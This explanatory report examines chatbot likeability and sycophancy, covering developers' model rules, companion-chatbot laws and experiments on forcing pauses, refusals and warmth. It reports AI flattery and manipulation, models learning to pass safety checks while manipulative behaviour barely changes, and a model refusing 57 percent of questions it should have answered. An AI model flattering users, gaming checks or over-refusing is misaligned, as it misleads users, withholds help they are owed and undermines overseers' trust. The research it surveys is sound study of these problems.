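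Recruitment is another problem, because only 9.4 percent of those who answered the initial survey for the 2023 forum ended up taking part. Weighting corrected the sample for characteristics such as age and education, but it can't fully correct for people's interest in spending a weekend discussing chatbots. A forum organised by an AI company may also influence what people think of AI. The share of participants who saw AI's impact as positive rose in all four countries, by 4 to 9 percentage points.

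The most serious limitation is that a forum can settle only part of the question. In the toy model, people can say how much comfort should count towards an answer's value, but only experiments can show how many errors a warm tone causes. A majority opinion also doesn't decide what other adults may choose for themselves, for the reasons given in the argument about paternalism. If three quarters of a forum oppose romantic chatbots, that doesn't show that one would harm the remaining quarter.

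### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading developers publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic released *Claude’s Constitution* in January 2026, describes it as the final authority on its vision for Claude, and uses it in training. OpenAI announced the current edition of its equivalent, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Both companies admit that their models don't always live up to these texts.

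Anthropic's rules on flattery follow from its rules on honesty. Claude shouldn't be sycophantic or tell even the white lies many people consider polite, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. It may appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. This is close to the distinction between informing a person's reasoning and bypassing it. Role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying, so Claude could mention a brother while playing a character but not sincerely claim to have one.

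Anthropic applies the trusted-friend standard described earlier to engagement. For reliance, it asks whether the person would endorse relying on Claude if they thought about it. Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should help them learn. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should show that it cares about them having other support too.

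Anthropic wants Claude to be warm. It also writes that encouraging "certain human-like qualities may be actively desirable", partly because it expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. Users can ask for blunt or harsh feedback. The constitution rules out some ways of being liked, but it does not aim to make Claude less likeable overall.

In the new edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI directly criticizes training for approval. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't anticipate. In the same passage, OpenAI warns against the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what someone really wants. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it shouldn't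 treat its own prediction as the user's decision. With the man who skipped his sister's birthday dinner, the model could ask how she might read his message and then leave the choice to him.

The principle about reliance is more general. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition from a year earlier, was more specific about companionship. Its section on respecting users' real-world ties discouraged language that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance. That edition also asked the model to be a firm sounding board for ideas instead of a source of constant praise. Mowshowitz considers the two editions similar in philosophy and practice.

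The two companies differ most on warmth, which Anthropic treats as part of Claude's character and OpenAI increasingly leaves to the user. OpenAI has removed most of its detailed rules on style, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI also removed the instructions to be kind and to love humanity, which he doesn't consider matters of style.

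Leaving style to users respects their choices, but a model that learns from what a user seems to enjoy could start agreeing more as well as using more emojis, unless it treats the two differently. According to Mowshowitz, users can explicitly override any principle that OpenAI places at the "user level". A rule against flattery at that level would protect people who hadn't thought about it, but not those who asked for praise.

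Both documents describe how a model should behave, but neither specifies how much its developer should reward it for users' approval. A company could follow either one and still train on thumbs-up ratings. So neither text includes the mildest of the three proposals, which is to stop using approval as a training target. A company can also rewrite its own rules whenever it likes, as OpenAI did in October.

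### Three laws

Governments have acted mainly on companion chatbots and on manipulation. China's rules are the broadest. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. Under the draft, providers may not design a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. They must tell users they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. They must also watch for dependence and extreme distress and intervene when they find either. Minors need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. Chinese regulators reportedly issued a final version in April 2026, to take effect on July 15, and its requirements may differ from the draft's.

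The ban on certain design goals comes closer to restricting a chatbot's appeal than anything in the California or EU rules, but it targets dependence and isolation. A companion could be extremely well liked and still comply if its provider hadn't set out to make users dependent or isolated.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but exempts customer-service bots and some game characters and voice assistants. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must also have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, they must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

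When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that provision, which was the most relevant to the difference between liking and wanting.

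Reminders after two or three hours would come too late to address much of what the longer experiments found. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a few minutes of use a day was enough for people to grow attached. A timer might help the small group of very heavy users, but neither law's interval is based on an experiment described so far.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative systems since February 2, 2025. The ban applies to any AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, one that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social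 or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A chatbot that used false claims of love to get a lonely person to hand over their savings would probably meet all these conditions. A sympathetic tone that makes people slightly more willing to accept a wrong answer almost certainly wouldn't, because it would be hard to show that the tone was purposefully manipulative and harder to show that it significantly harmed any one person. The law's threshold applies case by case, while the argument from scale is about small effects on millions of people.

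These laws restrict particular features, such as concealing that a chatbot is an AI, or particular results, such as dependence and serious harm, but not likeability itself. The California law and the EU ban would not normally stop an assistant from telling a man that he owes his sister no apology. For protection from such ordinary flattery, users in California and Europe depend mostly on developers' own rules and on how well they train their models to follow them.

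## Tests of ways to limit approval without losing usefulness

Developers who want a model to follow such rules need methods that work, and they need to know how much each one lowers approval. Some methods change only how people receive the model's answers, while others change the answers themselves or what the model's training rewards.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a question before they can accept a machine's advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses interrupt snap judgments. Buçinca and colleagues ran an influential test with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before ChatGPT was released. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI that was right 75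 percent of the time suggested a swap. In some versions people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In others they first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64 percent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. With forcing, people followed the advice 48 percent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time. People without AI found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

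Across all the questions, though, people did equally well with and without forcing. Based on the figures, forcing seems to have lowered their success rate from about 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right. It led them to follow less bad advice but also less good advice, and because the AI was usually right, the losses nearly offset the gains.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people did best with the designs they liked least, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a five-point scale of how much they wanted to use the system often, people averaged 3.78 with immediate advice and 3.62 with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. The conclusion rests on a correlation between rating a system highly and doing worse when the AI was wrong. That might be because people inclined to trust AI like any version and follow its mistakes. Only people who enjoy hard thinking clearly preferred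 immediate advice (3.75 against 3.44), and they also gained most from forcing.

The choice of exercise also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI presented a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

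People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered the what-if question accepted it most often. That was the only statistically significant difference between the groups, so neither exercise was clearly better than no exercise. Users rated the what-if question as more helpful, so a developer who chose between the two exercises by ratings would have picked the one that left people accepting faulty work more often.

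### Popular advice and useful advice

Ratings were also a poor guide in a comparison of eight styles of advice. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true and let them request advice. On average, accuracy rose from 56 to 72 percent. The favourite style presented the relevant facts with extra context, but its gain of about 10 percentage points could have been due to chance. A direct statement of the key evidence and a step-by-step explanation both produced clear gains, but people ranked them in the middle.

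Unpopular styles weren't necessarily better either. The least popular style raised rival interpretations and didn't clearly improve accuracy. Another style mixed absurd details into the facts, such as a baseball player's career in underwater ping pong. It raised accuracy by nearly 18 points, perhaps because the nonsense made people more wary. These comparisons are exploratory, because each style was tested on a different set of five claims, and some sets may have been easier to judge. Confidence rose with all eight styles, including those that didn't clearly improve accuracy.

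A tool can also make people less sure of themselves without making them like it less. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 students learned a concept and solved a puzzle about weighing coins. Students with a plain chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 when tested. Students whose chatbot made them explain the concept back to it rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. A chatbot that gave hints but withheld the solution produced the clearest improvement, which was on the puzzle (d = 1.14 compared with the plain chatbot).

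Ratings of trust and user experience did not differ detectably between the groups. With about 21 students in each, the study could have missed a moderate loss of approval. The study versions also gave shorter answers and offered quizzes and summaries, so the hints may not fully explain the results. Even so, the result is encouraging for tutoring, where a plain chatbot is pleasant partly because it gives students a false sense of mastery.

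In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) tested a much more disruptive approach. They gave six designers an idea-generating AI tool that hid every second word of its suggestions, delivered them slowly or turned them into cryptic metaphors. One designer found the metaphors liberating because they left room for her own ideas. Another called the friction "just annoying" and wanted to get the ideas and move on.

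The annoyed designer had copied the AI's ideas word for word when nothing prevented it. Kocaballi and colleagues suggest that the people who most need friction may be the least willing to accept it. A study of six people can't establish this, and all six encountered the metaphors last, when they may have been tired. The result is also hard to reconcile with the meal experiment, in which the people who disliked forcing were those who enjoy thinking, so developers can't yet predict who will mind friction.

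### Refusing to answer

People dislike it more when a model admits it doesn't know the answer than when it tells them something false. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 replies to general questions. The replies were a mix of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, two or four refusals. People rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones but more satisfying than the refusals. On a five-point scale, a bare refusal scored about 1.2, while the reported averages imply about 3 for a false answer.

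Adding a brief reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 when there were two refusals but made no clear difference when there were four. Training a model on these ratings would therefore teach it to guess, even when the guess was certain to be wrong.

After the last question, however, people rated the system as a whole for qualities such as friendliness, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it again. These ratings were about the same whether the system had refused zero, two or four times. Asking people to rate a whole session might remove much of the penalty for an honest refusal. It wouldn't give the model extra credit, because people judged the remaining answers no more accurate when the system sometimes refused.

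Refusals can reduce usefulness more than they reduce approval. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers but also refused 57 percent of the questions it should have answered.

An adviser that hasn't been asked a direct question can also stay silent on some decisions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions. About half had an AI that advised on all eight. The others had read that their AI would speak only when its input was likely to help, and it stayed silent on two. In fact, the researchers chose the silences at random, and all the advice was sound.

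Both AIs advised on the last two decisions. Among the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, 53 percent of decisions followed the selective AI's advice, compared with 38 percent for the AI that always spoke. Among everyone else, the figures were 68 and 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap among the self-rated experts arose because they had grown tired of the AI that always spoke and followed its advice less as the session went on, not because they had become keener on the selective AI.

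Wolczynski and colleagues measured acceptance of advice rather than liking. Their result shows that an assistant can gain influence by saying less, which helps users only if the advice is good. An unreliable assistant could do more harm if it seemed selective about when to speak than if it spoke often.

### A test for unhealthy behaviour

Developers who want to limit particular features need a way to detect them. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a design code and a test based on it. Under the code, models should be open about not being human, protect users' relationships with other people, and not prolong conversations beyond what users came for. The test uses 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT, and checks the replies for 3,147 possible violations, such as claiming to have feelings or flattering the user. An adult can override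 the defaults, for instance by asking for role-play.

Grok 3 failed 67 percent of the checks, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 14 percent. GPT-6 Astra failed 19 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 29 percent. Failure rates in everyday use would be far lower, because the researchers selected messages that had led older models to break the rules. Giving a Claude model more time to reason made no difference, so the failures don't seem to come from a lack of thought.

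The newest models from four companies all used human-like speech less than their predecessors did. They improved least at disclosing that they were AI to users who seemed to think they were human, and Claude Opus 5.5 did 16 points worse on this than the previous Claude model. Companies have evidently been able to remove some human-like habits while neglecting disclosure, the safeguard that mattered most to participants in the 2023 public forum on chatbots.

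Huang and colleagues count behaviours that earlier research links to risk, but they don't measure whether anyone was harmed. Some of their rules are also debatable. For example, a model can fail by presenting itself as able to comfort a distressed user, which some people would consider helpful. The test doesn't measure approval either, so it can't show whether Grok became less popular as it improved on it.

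### Changing the instructions, the rewards and the settings

The simplest change is to instruct the model not to agree automatically. Naveed and Fain's objective version lost approval, but it was also blunt and sparing with praise. Pulipaka and colleagues avoided that coldness with a prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth, but they tested it only on simulated users, so they didn't learn what real people would think of it.

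If the developer can detect sycophancy, penalising it during training should have a more lasting effect than an instruction. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large the penalty should be, and checks like those in EUDAIMONIA could help detect the behaviour. But a model may learn only to pass the checks. In a similar case, Williams and colleagues found that adding safety examples improved test scores but barely changed manipulative behaviour. To guard against this, Huang and colleagues kept 229 longer conversations secret. Models that did well on the public messages mostly did well on these too, which suggests that the recent progress is real.

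A developer could ask people to rate a conversation days or weeks later. Suppose that w, the credit for pleasingness in the toy model, then fell from 0.5 to 0.18, in the same proportion as the appeal of relationship-seeking models faded in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. With c = 1, choosing answers by these later ratings would give a value of 1.61, compared with 0.89 for immediate ratings. That would recover nearly two thirds of the value lost by using immediate ratings instead of choosing on quality alone.

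The same delay would do little to reduce flattery, because people in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues continued to find it helpful. Neither trial trained a model on its later ratings. If a developer tried, many users would never reply, including those who had left in disgust, and a single rating might cover hundreds of answers. Delay is most promising when events reveal whether the advice was good. For example, a week after the quarrel, the man who skipped his sister's birthday dinner at least knows whether she has answered him.

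Removing human-like cues may barely reduce a model's usefulness, judging by the less human-sounding model that Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky trained. But their annotators rated single answers, and people who have confided in an AI companion for months might object more.

Letting users set the tone should reduce approval the least, since anyone who wants warmth can have it. The setting is safe only if it changes nothing but the tone, so developers should run the same tests of accuracy and agreement at every tone setting.

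Developers should be more cautious about letting users decide how readily a model answers, because the users most likely to choose a confident assistant may also be the most easily fooled by its mistakes. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with a difference of 0.93 points among people with a weak need for definite answers.

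### A medical question answered three ways

Suppose a woman writes that her father has chest pain and that she has read coughing can stop a heart attack. One assistant says how frightening this must be and tells her that hard coughing can help until the pain passes. A second replies, "False. Coughing does not stop a heart attack. Call an ambulance." A third tells her to call an ambulance now because coughing won't stop a heart attack, and adds that many people have heard the same tip and that she was right to check.

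The warm, correct answer should get more approval than the curt one, judging by how people rated Naveed and Fain's blunt version. It might get less than the warm, wrong one because it contradicts something she hoped was true, but the loss is probably small. Participants in the study of refusals were about 0.75 points more satisfied with true answers than with false ones, even though no one told them which were which. Those questions didn't involve the participants' own beliefs, so the advantage could be smaller for her.

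The developer bears a larger burden. Simple fine-tuning for warmth can add medical errors, so an assistant that is both warm and right takes better training and more testing than one that is only warm.

A warm tone that helps this woman accept a true answer would also help someone with a different question accept a false one. In the earlier calculation from the quiz experiment, warmth helped if the assistant was right more than about 77 percent of the time. That calculation assumed that believing a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one. If believing a wrong medical answer does ten times as much harm, the assistant has to be right about 97 percent of the time before warmth helps. The rates are partly invented, but they show why a tone that suits questions about cooking may not suit questions about drug doses.

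A developer can reduce this danger without making the assistant colder. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, propose conditions under which a person is justified in relying on an answer. The system has to make its limits clear, let the user inspect and challenge the answer, and treat what the user knows as worth considering. When the system states its limits, they want it to tell the user what to do, not just that the answer is uncertain. Here the assistant could say that she should call now because it can't judge her father's heart from a message. None of these conditions requires an unfriendly tone, and a curt answer that ignored her description of his symptoms could fail the third.

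### Which remedies need lower liking

A model can correct a mistaken user and still be just as warm. It will still lose some approval, because people like having their side taken, so a developer who insists on the highest possible ratings can't make this change. But the model doesn't need to be blunt, and bluntness may have caused part of the loss in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

Refusals and forced pauses are different because they withhold something the user wants at that moment, so users will almost inevitably approve less of the individual reply. Approval of the product as a whole held up in the experiments on refusals and study tools, though neither followed people for longer than a session. A developer using these methods can't treat every low rating as a fault, but the product may still be popular.

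The case for lowering approval of the whole product is strongest for companions that try to form a bond. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, liking and attachment peaked at the same setting, so a developer who wants less attachment probably has to give up some liking. The case for a cold manner is much weaker for ordinary assistants. Naveed and Fain's blunt version didn't help people write better emails. The probing questions tested by Sabouri and colleagues took people 18 seconds longer per claim than a direct answer and didn't make them any more accurate.
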